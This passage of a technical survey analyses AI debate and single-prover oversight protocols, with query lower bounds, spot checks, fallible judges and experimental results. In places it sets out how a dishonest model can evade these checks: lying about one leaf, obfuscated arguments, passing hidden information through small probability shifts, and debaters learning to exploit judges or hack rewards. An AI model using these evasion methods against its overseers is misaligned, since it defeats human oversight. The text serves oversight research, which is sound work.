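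Suppose Alice has a tree in which every claim stays within the limit, and she can answer every subclaim that comes up. If she is honest, she wins every debate, whatever Bob picks, because her labels pass both checks and agree with the judge at the leaf. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for her, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative against every possible opponent.

Li and colleagues also describe Bob's sampling as dominant, which is too strong for a single debate, because a Bob who knew which leaf was false could pick it and win for certain. Over enough debates, however, sampling catches a false claim almost every time, so no other strategy can do much better. A better-informed Bob can still use what he knows, because Alice's guarantee holds however he picks.

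Bob's sampling doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, whereas the estimator Bob has to be trained against her. Sampling also requires no knowledge of the subject, so a program that solves the linear program and draws random numbers could replace him. Obfuscation can't affect this program because it doesn't search for the flaw.

The guarantee is also worst-case. Its only randomness comes from Bob's picks, so it holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Li and colleagues expect training towards dominant strategies to be more stable in practice, but report no experiments.

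Debates used as a training signal can be about different claims. An honest Alice never loses, while an Alice who always lies loses at least one debate in ρ^d on average. The overseer needs to repeat debates on one claim only to get a reliable verdict on that claim.

Alice may have several honest arguments that pass the checks, and she can win with any of them. Holland and colleagues studied a similar freedom in doubly-efficient debate with varying answers. A debater can pass the judge information about an unrelated question by shifting each stated probability by an amount too small to change the outcome. The total information passed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

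### Why checking costs less than evaluating

A lone overseer needs at least 13,611 queries on the hardest labellings, far more than 1,024, because it has no labelling from Alice to test. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) call testing a proposed labelling "certification" in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*. The checker knows the proposal in advance, and must accept if the real labels match it and reject if they lead to the opposite verdict. If the labels differ from the proposal without changing the verdict, either response is allowed. Certification can't be harder than evaluating the tree, because the checker has fewer cases to tell apart.

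Kayal and colleagues show that a checker that may never err has to read a full certificate, a set of leaves that settles the verdict by itself, even if it makes random choices. If the checker may err with a small fixed probability, the number of leaves it has to read is within a constant factor of the fractional block sensitivity.

Gilmer and colleagues place the quantity in a chain of four:

sensitivity ≤ block sensitivity ≤ fractional block sensitivity ≤ certificate size.

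Sensitivity counts the single labels that reverse the claim, and block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that share no subclaims. When the claim is a majority of three subclaims and all three labels agree, no single label reverses it, so the sensitivity is 0. Flipping any two labels does reverse it, but any two pairs overlap, so the block sensitivity is 1. The fractional block sensitivity is 3/2, and a certificate needs 2 subclaims. When the labels split two to one, all four measures equal 2.

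Over ten levels, the certificate has 1,024 leaves whether the labelling is split or unanimous. On a split labelling, random debates need 4,714 queries to reach 99%, so an overseer does better to have Alice name all 1,024 leaves and read every one, which gives certainty with less than a quarter as many queries. On a unanimous labelling, random debates reach 99% with about a quarter as many queries as the certificate needs. This difference grows with wider majorities. If all 99 papers support a claim, a certificate needs 50 of them, while the fractional block sensitivity is 1.98.

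### Why no checker can do much better

For the lower bound, Li and colleagues give the checking side every advantage they can. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as one checker, who sees the whole tree from the start, chooses each query in light of earlier answers, and may question Alice without limit. Suppose every claim in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ under some labelling. A checker that errs with probability at most ε, on this labelling and on any other that reverses the root, then needs

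m ≥ (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d

judgement queries. For an error rate of 1%, this is 1,004 queries on a split labelling of the ten-level majority tree and 57 on a unanimous one. At any fixed error rate, the lower bound and the number of debates in the protocol differ only by a constant factor.

The proof starts with a split labelling whose root is true and constructs a second labelling that makes the root false but differs only at a leaf the checker is unlikely to query. Two of the root's subclaims are true, and one of these receives at most half of the checker's expected queries. The path to the leaf goes through that subclaim, then through the less queried of its two true subclaims, and so on down the tree. The leaf receives at most 1/1,024 of the expected queries, but changing its label reverses every claim on the path, including the root.

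A checker that makes 100 queries therefore reads this leaf with probability below 10%. If it doesn't read the leaf, its verdict can't depend on the leaf's label, because its queries get the same answers under both labellings and a dishonest Alice can say exactly what an honest one would have said if the leaf were true.

On a unanimous labelling, the proof follows the two least queried of each claim's three subclaims, instead of just one. Those two receive at most two thirds of the claim's queries, so after ten levels the proof reaches 1,024 leaves that together receive at most one query in 58.

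For other combining rules, we instead choose a sensitive block at random with probability proportional to its weight. Each subclaim belongs to the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ, so the block receives at most 1/ρ of the queries on average, and at least one block receives no more than that. Repeating the choice at each of the d levels reduces the share to at most ρ^(−d).

This multiplication from level to level is a reason to use the fractional version. Gilmer and colleagues found that ordinary block sensitivity can grow faster than its value for a single level suggests, which earlier researchers had overlooked. One function of six inputs has block sensitivity 4 for every labelling, but when copies of the function are stacked in a tree, block sensitivity grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level.

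### What the lower bound assumes

Each assumption leaves a way for a checker to need fewer queries:

- **Distinct leaves.** One answer settles every leaf that asks the same question.
- **Black-box judgement.** The proof changes some answers and leaves all the others alone, which a known pattern in the overseer's answers could rule out. Chen and colleagues show that one query can suffice, against a prover with limited computing power, if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at some points constrain its values elsewhere.
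- **Sensitivity of at least ρ at every claim.** One sturdy claim is enough to lower the ρ that the theorem can use. A more general version in the same paper uses the sensitivity of the tree as a whole. If five levels of the majority tree split and five are unanimous, that is 2^5·(3/2)^5, or 243.

The theorem also treats whatever the tree computes as the truth of the root. Li and colleagues say in their introduction that the bound applies to the best decomposition of a claim, but the proof fixes one tree. It doesn't rule out that a different tree, using different evidence, could check the claim with fewer queries.

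### How one query can still be enough

Doubly-efficient debate settles the ten-level majority tree with a single judgement query. This is consistent with the lower bound of about 1,000 queries, because Bob first has to predict the leaf answers to find the wrong entry. These predictions count as queries in the lower bound, where Bob and the judge are a single checker and Bob can learn a black box's answers only by querying it.

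The same applies to the 16 to 19 bits in *Debate is efficient with your time*, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only what the judge reads.

The lower bound therefore applies to the total number of judgements, not to the number a person has to make. If a model can predict a person's answers almost perfectly, it can make the exponentially many judgements and leave one question for the person. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob predicts nothing, so the judge makes every query. An overseer with a reliable Bob would choose to have the model predict the answers, and one whose Bob can't find the flaw would need Li and colleagues' protocol.

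The bound doesn't count Alice's work, since her word isn't evidence, but the protocol still requires her to know a great deal. In each debate on the ten-level tree, an honest Alice splits ten claims and labels 30 subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that she can label each one within a fixed time. If she could label a subclaim only by evaluating the tree below it, she might have to evaluate all 59,049 leaves in the first round alone.

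### Is Bob's linear program easy?

Bob needs no judgement queries to solve the dual program, but he may need a lot of computation. The program has one weight for each subclaim and one condition for each sensitive block. With q subclaims, there can be up to 2^q − 1 blocks (seven for a majority of three). Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable, which is true for simple combining rules but not for every rule.

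Majorities are easy at any width because all the true subclaims play the same role. The fractional block sensitivity is the number of true subclaims divided by the number that would have to be wrong to change the result. Bob picks among the true subclaims with equal probability.

If some pieces of evidence count for more than others, the program matches one that economists study. In a coalitional game, a group of players earns a reward together, and some smaller coalitions could earn it without the rest. The cost of stability is the smallest outside subsidy that lets the group pay each of these coalitions enough to stay. Bob's weights are the payments, the sensitive blocks are the coalitions, and the total is 1 plus the subsidy. When there are n equal players and any k or more of them could earn the reward without the rest, *On α-roughly weighted games* (2011) cites a subsidy of n/k − 1,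 which gives the same formula for majorities.

For unequal votes, *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) gives an efficient method when the votes are small whole numbers. It proves that the problem is coNP-hard when the votes are written as long binary numbers, so there is probably no efficient exact method in that case. Efficient approximations can still come as close to the optimum as one likes.

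Bob can use approximate weights as long as the weights in every sensitive block still add up to at least 1. If the total of all his weights is 1% too high at each level, ten levels need about 10% more debates. The same paper also gives a simple rule that comes within a factor of 2, but over ten levels that could multiply the number of debates by 1,024.

For a combining rule without such structure, Bob may have to go through its truth table. *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* describes a method for ordinary block sensitivity whose running time grows like N^2.322·log N for a table with N rows. The table has about a million rows for 20 subclaims and about 6 × 10^29 for 99. The parties choose the rule before the debate, so they can avoid rules that Bob can't handle.

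### How much the argument changes the base

Exponential growth with depth is unavoidable if the tree and labelling are fixed, judgement is black-box, and every claim has a sensitivity of at least some ρ above 1. ρ depends on the combining rule and on how the subclaims divide. The next table gives the sensitivity of several whole trees, each with ten levels, three subclaims per claim and 59,049 leaves.

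| Combining rule and labels | Sensitivity of the whole tree | Leaves in the smallest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 59,049 | 59,049 |
| AND, root true | 59,049 | 59,049 |
| Majority, split | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| AND and OR in turn | 243 | 243 |
| Majority, unanimous | 58 | 1,024 |
| AND, root false | 1 | 1 |

Growth disappears when ρ is 1. This happens if one true subclaim is enough to prove each claim, because Alice can name it and Bob has nothing else to check. A tree made only of such claims takes one query at any depth. Rules that require slightly more evidence still need few queries. If a claim needs any two of five pieces of evidence and all five are sound, four of them would have to be wrong to reverse it, so ρ is 5/4. A tree with ten levels of such claims has a sensitivity of about 9. However, two sound pieces must really be enough to establish the claim.

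Alice can also lower ρ by finding better evidence for the same rule. When the rule is a majority over 99 papers, the first few extra papers lower ρ the most. The last column below shows ρ^3 for a three-level tree, which has 970,299 leaves.

| Papers that support each claim | Papers that must be wrong to reverse it | ρ | ρ^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 16,581 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
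| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

The number of debates the overseer can run determines which of these arguments are admissible. An overseer who can run 1,000 debates and wants to catch false claims 95% of the time can set ρ to about 6.9 in a tree of three levels, which allows majorities with at least 58 of 99 papers in favour. In a tree of ten levels, the same number of debates allows only ρ = 1.79, which admits a majority of three only if it is unanimous. An honest Alice therefore has a reason to look for shallow arguments with more evidence than they need. If she can't find one within the limit, she loses even though she is right, so the overseer shouldn't take a rejection for sensitivity as evidence that the opposite claim is true.

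With black-box judgements, testing a proof in which every step matters takes about as much work as reading the whole proof. To reduce that work, Li and colleagues suggest relaxing the black-box assumption or using what Bob knows. In their protocol, Bob picks at random even if he could solve the same problems as Alice. They leave open whether another protocol could use that ability, or the limits of Alice's computing power, to make checking less work.

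## Can one untrusted model be checked cheaply without an opponent?

If a program takes Bob's place in Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice is the only model involved. Cryptographers have studied this arrangement since 1985 as interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a single untrusted prover. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues asked how far interactive proofs can replace debate.

### What the classical method has to know

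The theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that debate reaches with two. Its main tool also works for counting. Suppose Alice claims to know how many of the 59,049 leaves in the ten-level majority tree are true. Give each leaf an address of ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2. There is a polynomial P(x₁, …, x₁₀), of degree at most 2 in each variable, that equals 1 at the address of every true leaf and 0 at the address of every false one. All calculations are modulo a large prime p:

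1. Alice sends a quadratic g(x₁) and claims that it is the sum of P over all values of the other nine digits.
2. The overseer checks that g(0) + g(1) + g(2) equals Alice's total, and picks a random number r₁ below p. Alice now has to defend g(r₁) as the sum of P(r₁, x₂, …, x₁₀) over the other nine digits.
3. They do the same for each remaining digit, until the overseer needs only the single value P(r₁, …, r₁₀).

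If Alice's total is wrong, she has to send a wrong quadratic to pass the first check. Two different quadratics agree on at most two of the p possible values, so her error goes undetected over the ten rounds with probability at most 20/p. If p is a 20-digit prime, this probability is negligible, and she sends only 30 numbers.

The last value, P(r₁, …, r₁₀), is the difficult one. If a known formula generated the labels, the overseer could compute this value by substituting r₁ to r₁₀ into the formula. But if the labels are human judgements, the value is the "answer" to a leaf whose address contains digits such as 48,213, and no such leaf exists. The overseer could calculate it from real answers, but would generally need all 59,049 of them.

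### Proofs that relativise

A result about proof systems relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle computes. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because the judge asks only ordinary questions. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses fixed in advance, some PSPACE problems have answers that no single prover can prove to the judge. Even if such an oracle accepted the artificial addresses, its answers there would not fit the polynomial.

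Chen and colleagues cite the view of AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, because human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues similarly say that the classical methods would need to "read the code" behind human judgement.

This is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply to tasks that have a full formal description. For some of those tasks, researchers have trained models to prove to an ordinary verifier that their answers are correct. A protocol can also relativise without being useful. The 2018 debate theorem relativises, but an obfuscated argument can still defeat debaters with limited computing power.

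### When the output depends on every answer

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that in the random oracle model (ROM), no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that queries the oracle. The result holds even if the prover and verifier may exchange many messages and the protocol has to stop only cheaters with limited computing power.

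Intuitively, if an output depends on every answer, the overseer has to check every answer. Suppose exactly one leaf is false in the tree of ANDs with 59,049 leaves. Alice pretends that this leaf is true and otherwise follows the honest instructions. Her messages are exactly what an honest Alice would send if the leaf were true, so the overseer can notice the lie only by asking about that leaf. If the overseer asks m questions, there is at least one leaf it asks about with probability at most m/59,049, and the false leaf could be that one. So if an honest Alice must always pass, the overseer needs at least 29,525 questions to catch a dishonest one at least half the time.

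Cryptography can show that Alice calculated correctly from certain answers, but not that the overseer would have given those answers, so it doesn't remove this obstacle. An honest Bob who knows which leaf is false can remove it by naming that leaf.

The computation behind the formal proof has the same structure. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, compare it to a search for a molecule that passes every test in a series of laboratory tests. One failed test rules a molecule out, so every result matters.

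### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering computations that tolerate some wrong answers. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A changed answer may lead to new questions, but the oracle answers those correctly, and only the altered answers count toward the fraction. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little.

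Their simplest protocol has four steps:

1. Alice works through the whole computation and lists every question with its answer.
2. She sends the overseer a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that commits her to its contents.
3. She proves that the list behind the fingerprint leads to the output she claims. The proof uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, and it stays short even if the computation is long.
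4. The overseer picks 2/ε positions in the list at random. Alice reveals those entries, and the overseer answers the same questions to check them.

The third step is an ordinary calculation that needs no oracle queries, because the answers are already in the list. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the spot checks miss all of them with probability below 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct.

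Alice has to produce all the answers, as in doubly-efficient debate, but she can be less accurate. An honest Alice who mispredicts one leaf in 1,000 still passes 116 spot checks 89% of the time.

The fingerprint stops only cheaters that run in polynomial time. If Alice had unlimited computing power, she could find two lists with the same fingerprint and reveal entries from whichever suited her. Relying on the fingerprint to check an actual AI system therefore requires trusting the hash function.

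Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against cheaters with unlimited computing power. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few positions of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. The overseer has no trusted copy of the list, so Alice supplies the entries. The overseer checks her answers directly, and she uses a classical interactive proof to show that she derived the questions correctly from the original claim.

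This last proof fails if the questions depend on earlier answers. The protocol then works backwards through the levels of dependence, with a new proximity proof for each level. But a proximity proof accepts any list close enough to a valid one, so Alice could choose among several lists after seeing which positions the overseer wants. To prevent this, she must first send a checksum for each level, calculated with an error-correcting code. No two lists close to the true one have the same checksum, so each checksum commits her to a single list.

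The next table lists the required resources up to constant and logarithmic factors. L is the number of levels of dependent questions, and 2^(−σ) is the chance that the overseer is fooled.

| Setting | Cheaters it stops | Judgement queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | all | σ/ε | circuit depth |
| ε-robust, dependent questions | all | σL/ε | L × circuit depth |
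| ε-robust, dependent questions | efficient ones | 1/ε | constant |
| Answers follow a low-degree polynomial | efficient ones | 1 | log n |

### One query to an oracle with algebraic structure

The protocol in the last row doesn't require robustness, but the oracle has to be a polynomial of low degree. Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question written as a number and F(i) is its answer. She proves that the computation produces her output when it uses these questions and answers. The overseer then picks a random point u, Alice reveals G(u) and F(u), and the overseer asks the oracle the single question G(u).

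If any of Alice's answers is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. With 59,049 questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than about 5.9 million points. If the overseer chooses at random from 2^128 points, the probability of picking one where they agree is below one in 10^31. The guarantee also assumes that Alice can't break the commitments, which rely on a hard lattice problem.

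This protocol has the same difficulty as IP = PSPACE, because G(u) is almost never a real question. Chen and colleagues state that the oracle must answer at such artificial points too. They suggest databases as an application, since every database has a low-degree polynomial that matches its entries. But the obvious way to calculate the polynomial at an artificial point combines all the entries, so the single query may take a lot of computation for whoever runs the database. When the oracle is human judgement, nobody knows what an answer at such a point would mean. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

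### Where the depth of the tree goes

The depth of a decomposition tree doesn't appear in any of the query counts for robust computations, but ε depends on it. In the ten-level majority tree with unanimous labels, reversing the root means changing two of the three subclaims under each reversed claim. This changes 1,024 leaves, a fraction (2/3)^10 or 1.7% of the total, so 1/ε is about 58. At twenty levels it is about 3,325. The number of spot checks therefore grows like 1.5^d, where d is the depth, and no majority-of-three tree with more than 11 levels can tolerate wrong answers at 1% of its leaves.

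On a split labelling, a single leaf can reverse the root at any depth. The overseer therefore needs about 3^d uniform spot checks, which saves essentially nothing. Weighted sampling needs about 2^d checks, because it samples only leaves that could matter given Alice's labels. Li and colleagues point out that ε-robustness is the special case in which every answer has the same weight. The table compares the two methods, leaving out the factor for the desired reliability.

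| Tree and labels | Leaves that reverse the root | Uniform sampling, 1/ε | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, ten levels, unanimous | 1,024 | 58 | 58 |
| Majority of three, five levels unanimous and five split | 32 | 1,845 | 243 |
| Majority of three, ten levels, split | 1 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| Majority of 99, three levels, two thirds true | 4,913 | 198 | 59 |

Robustness is a property of the true answers, which the overseer doesn't know, whereas Li and colleagues apply their limit to the labels that Alice claims, which anyone can inspect. If the root is false but changing one leaf would make it true, Alice can lie about that leaf and pass 116 spot checks 99.8% of the time. If the overseer knew that the true labels were as robust as possible, it wouldn't need Alice. Only a unanimous labelling can withstand 1,023 changes, so the overseer could answer any one leaf and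 know the root.

If the questions are fixed in advance, spot checking could use Li and colleagues' rule and require Alice to prove that her own list is robust. Then, if the root had the opposite value, more than a fraction ε of her answers would have to be wrong, and the sample would probably include one of the wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues hope that redundancy can make many tasks robust, but leave open how to formalise this. Simple repetition protects against random mistakes but does not increase ε. Suppose five people answer every leaf question and the majority decides. On a split labelling, Alice now has to alter three answers out of 295,245 instead of one out of 59,049. This is a smaller fraction, so 1/ε rises to 98,415.

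### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues propose a third way around the impossibility result, which needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, and anyone with the public key can verify it. Alice collects the signed answers and proves that they are genuine and lead to her output. To invent an answer, she would have to forge a signature. Verifying her proof requires no further queries to the oracle and little computation, assuming secure hash functions.

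How much work the overseer saves depends on who signs the leaf answers. If the overseer has to sign them, the ten-level majority tree still needs a full certificate of 1,024 signed judgements, because a model can't predict a person's signature even if it can predict their answer. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could sign the answers of a database or a model, though a signature on a model's answer proves only that the model gave it, not that a person would agree. The method works best when signed answers can be reused. For example, a laboratory can sign a toxicity result once to support any number of later claims about it.

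Chiesa and colleagues, who were mainly interested in privacy, asked whether Alice could prove a claim about confidential data, such as the structure of an unpublished molecule, without revealing the data. With an unsigned oracle this is impossible in general, even if the overseer may do more work than the original computation. To check a test result, the overseer has to say which molecule to test, so it has to know the structure. Adding an opponent, Bob, doesn't help. If Bob knows the structure, he may be dishonest and reveal it to the overseer. If he doesn't know it, the overseer could run an honest Bob as part of its own procedure, and the argument against a single prover applies again.

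### One model or two

Chen and colleagues are most concerned about debate's assumption that one of the two models is truthful. Whether this holds depends on the models' incentives and on lying being harder than refuting a lie. With a single prover, the overseer can reject a false claim even if no model is honest.

Defenders of debate can answer that training should produce honesty. Each debater gains by exposing the other's lies, and in Li and colleagues' protocol honest play is a dominant strategy. The developer still has to show that training worked. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), one of the main claims a developer must defend is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. Guan and Hou's small models did not come close to the intended strategies. Chen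 and colleagues also question the assumption of equal ability, which matters for prover-estimator debate but much less for doubly-efficient debate.

Defenders can also cite tasks for which spot checks work badly, such as Chen and colleagues' own opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is wrong, an overseer who checks 200 at random has only a 20% chance of finding it, whereas Bob can point it out if he has recognised the error.

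But the disagreement largely disappears where Bob only samples. If the overseer runs Bob's linear program, Li and colleagues' protocol becomes a single-prover proof that works even against an Alice with unlimited computing power, without hash functions or signatures. It also lets Alice choose how to break up each claim as the argument proceeds, whereas Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation beforehand. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of checking an AI on a task for which the overseer has no such description.

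## What changes with fallible judges and real models?

Most of the counts so far assume an overseer who answers every leaf question correctly. Suppose instead that each answer is right 80% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The overseer can then ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. Three answers raise the accuracy to 89.6%, seven to 96.7% and thirteen to 99.3%.

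### What random errors cost

Thirteen answers are enough if the debate depends on only one leaf, as it does in doubly-efficient debate when the debaters can predict everything else. An overseer working alone through the ten-level majority tree needs more answers per leaf. With thirteen, the majority answer would still be wrong at about 410 of the 59,049 leaves. For a 99% chance that none is wrong, the error rate per leaf must be one in 5.9 million, which takes 59 answers per leaf.

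| Task, with 99% reliability | Answers per leaf | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 13 | 13 |
| Simple randomised method, ten levels, split labelling | 53 | 964,000 |
| Every leaf, ten levels | 59 | 3.5 million |
| Every leaf, twenty levels | 107 | 373 billion |

The number of answers needed per leaf grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves. Each extra level triples the leaves but adds only about five answers per leaf. A tree of depth d has 3^d leaves, and the logarithm of 3^d is proportional to d, so random error multiplies the overseer's work by at most a constant times the depth and leaves the base of the exponential unchanged.

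If the overseer stops asking about a leaf once one answer leads by twelve, it needs 20 answers per leaf on average instead of 59. It also doesn't always need every leaf to be right. On a unanimous labelling, one answer per leaf is enough, because the majorities higher up correct the mistakes. An error rate of 20% at the leaves falls to 10.4% one level up, 3% at the next and 0.3% at the third. On a split labelling, the error rate roughly doubles at each level, and an overseer that uses a fixed number of answers needs 41 per leaf.

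Whether the logarithm can be avoided altogether depends on the combining rule. In *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?*, Ben-David, Göös and colleagues (2020) model an unreliable answer as an extra level of the tree, replacing each leaf with a long hidden list in which either one third or two thirds of the entries are "true". Reading a random entry is like asking a judge who is right two times in three. To find the parity of n such leaves, a checker has to read on the order of n·log n entries, even if it may give up on almost every run and is judged only on the rest.

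A similar theorem holds for the majority of n leaves. In that case the lists are either entirely "false" or half "true", so only "false" entries can mislead, but the logarithm is still necessary. This theorem concerns a single wide majority, such as a vote among thousands of papers, and doesn't settle how much repetition a tree of three-way majorities needs.

Neither OR nor AND ever needs the logarithmic factor, since AND is the same problem with true and false exchanged. Suppose an overseer is looking for one false leaf among 59,049. It can drop a leaf once "true" answers outnumber "false" answers by three, and declare it false once "false" answers lead by twelve. This takes about five answers per true leaf, however many leaves there are. The overseer misses the false leaf with probability 1/64 and wrongly declares at least one true leaf false with probability about 0.35%.

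Random error is a particular problem for Li and colleagues' protocol because it treats a single loss as proof that Alice is dishonest. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of surviving 21 debates, and the protocol needs 4,714 of them on a split labelling. The overseer can fix this by repeating the question only when the first answer goes against Alice, until one answer leads by nine. Because the first answer wrongly favours a dishonest Alice one time in five, the number of debates rises to 5,893. If Alice is honest, about 1,179 of these need follow-up questions, which take 15 more answers per debate. The total is roughly 24,000 answers, or 393 hours at one minute each, compared with 79 hours for a perfect judge.

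### Errors that repetition cannot remove

A judge can also be right 80% of the time by getting the same fifth of the questions wrong every time, in which case asking again doesn't correct its mistakes. In the ten-level majority tree, about 11,810 leaves would have the wrong answer however often the overseer asked.

A debate can make such errors worse because the debaters influence which leaf the judge sees. If Bob can predict the judge's mistakes, he can steer an honest Alice to one of those 11,810 leaves and beat her every time. If the mistakes have no pattern, picking subclaims at random limits her losses to about one debate in five on a unanimous labelling, but training may create a pattern. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a judge's accuracy on ordinary questions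 would overstate its accuracy at the end of a debate.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) proposes dealing with this by letting Bob overrule the judge on a limited set of questions. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, and he may replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any other answer. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of an agreed distribution of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every set of errors up to that size.

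If the agreed distribution is uniform over the leaves of the ten-level majority tree, ε has the same limits as in Chen and colleagues' spot checks. Alice wins on a unanimous labelling if ε is below 1.7%, but she loses on a split labelling if ε is large enough for Bob to mark even one leaf.

In practice, the distribution is hard to choose. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally receive, while trained debaters ask strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but an error rate measured on everyday questions is a poor estimate of how often people get the debaters' questions wrong.

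Bob's rule also has to cover far too many possible questions for him to list. Under the proposal, the developers therefore save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether to reject each question, and the developers reset him after every decision so that he applies the same policy throughout. They also test him on sampled questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must have thought about a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving didn't know how to build his policy gradually as the debate moves down the tree.

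One reader objected that ε could let Bob overrule everything relevant to a claim, because the relevant questions may be a tiny fraction of the distribution if it covers all questions of a certain kind. ε is also hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. A reply suggested estimating it with larger teams that have more time and expertise, or raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then reducing it slightly. The second method finds the largest error rate at which arguments are still useful, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

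### Experiments with debate and critique

Early experiments with language models gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text being discussed, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) found small or no gains when the judge could see the whole problem. When the judge can't see the text, a debater can help just by quoting the right passage.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the second setting. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A critic, which was free to agree, then argued its own view, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a program could check.

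In three of five model pairings, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score rose mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and debate had no measurable effect. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

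Adding further rounds of rebuttal after a single critique made no measurable difference. A single critique resembles the step in the theory where Bob names a faulty entry and the judge checks it. For example, a critic who supplies an input on which a program fails gives the judge something small to verify. But the judge still sees the whole problem and answer, and the debate doesn't go down a tree.

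Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics with 507 people and several models as judges. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read at most about 600 words before choosing between two statements. Each person judged only one debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, which is why many initial accuracies are near 50%.

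| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The two rows for models come from tests in which the models received no prior belief. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but across the experiments debate didn't reliably help model judges. Larger panels, tested with three to seven judges, didn't help significantly either. If seven judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 97% of the time. Model judges probably share too many mistakes for this calculation to apply.

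Even for people, 57.6% is far below the 80% assumed above. If each answer had that chance of being right and errors were independent, the majority of thirteen answers would be right only about 71% of the time. The debated statements were also whole claims, so they were closer to the root of a tree than to its leaves.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts mediation techniques to help a weak judge evaluate stronger models, and reports better results than debate on three sets of expert-level questions. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from debate. Splitting the search for sabotage into narrow parallel checks may have helped, but the gain was within noise.

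Researchers have also used debate to train models. In their survey of this work, Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training with AI feedback. A query bound can't show which of these effects will be stronger, because it takes the judge's answers as given.

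None of these studies measured how the number of judgements grows with the depth of a decomposition. They compared formats of a fixed length, or added rebuttals about the same answer. Gandhi and colleagues varied depth in their crafting puzzles, but a program checked every subtask, so they counted the models' steps rather than an overseer's answers. To test the bounds, researchers would have to build trees of several depths, hide a wrong leaf in each, and count the judgements needed to reach the same accuracy at each depth.

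Such an experiment would also need debaters who can't find the flaw. In a comment on prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that experiments since the original human debates had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped that new datasets would help expose the problem.

### How much stronger the debaters are

The judge's accuracy may also depend on how capable the debaters are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In an ordinary game, a player 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. The researchers gave each model a general rating from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in four games. One of these was debate, with the judge as overseer and the debaters as the opponent.

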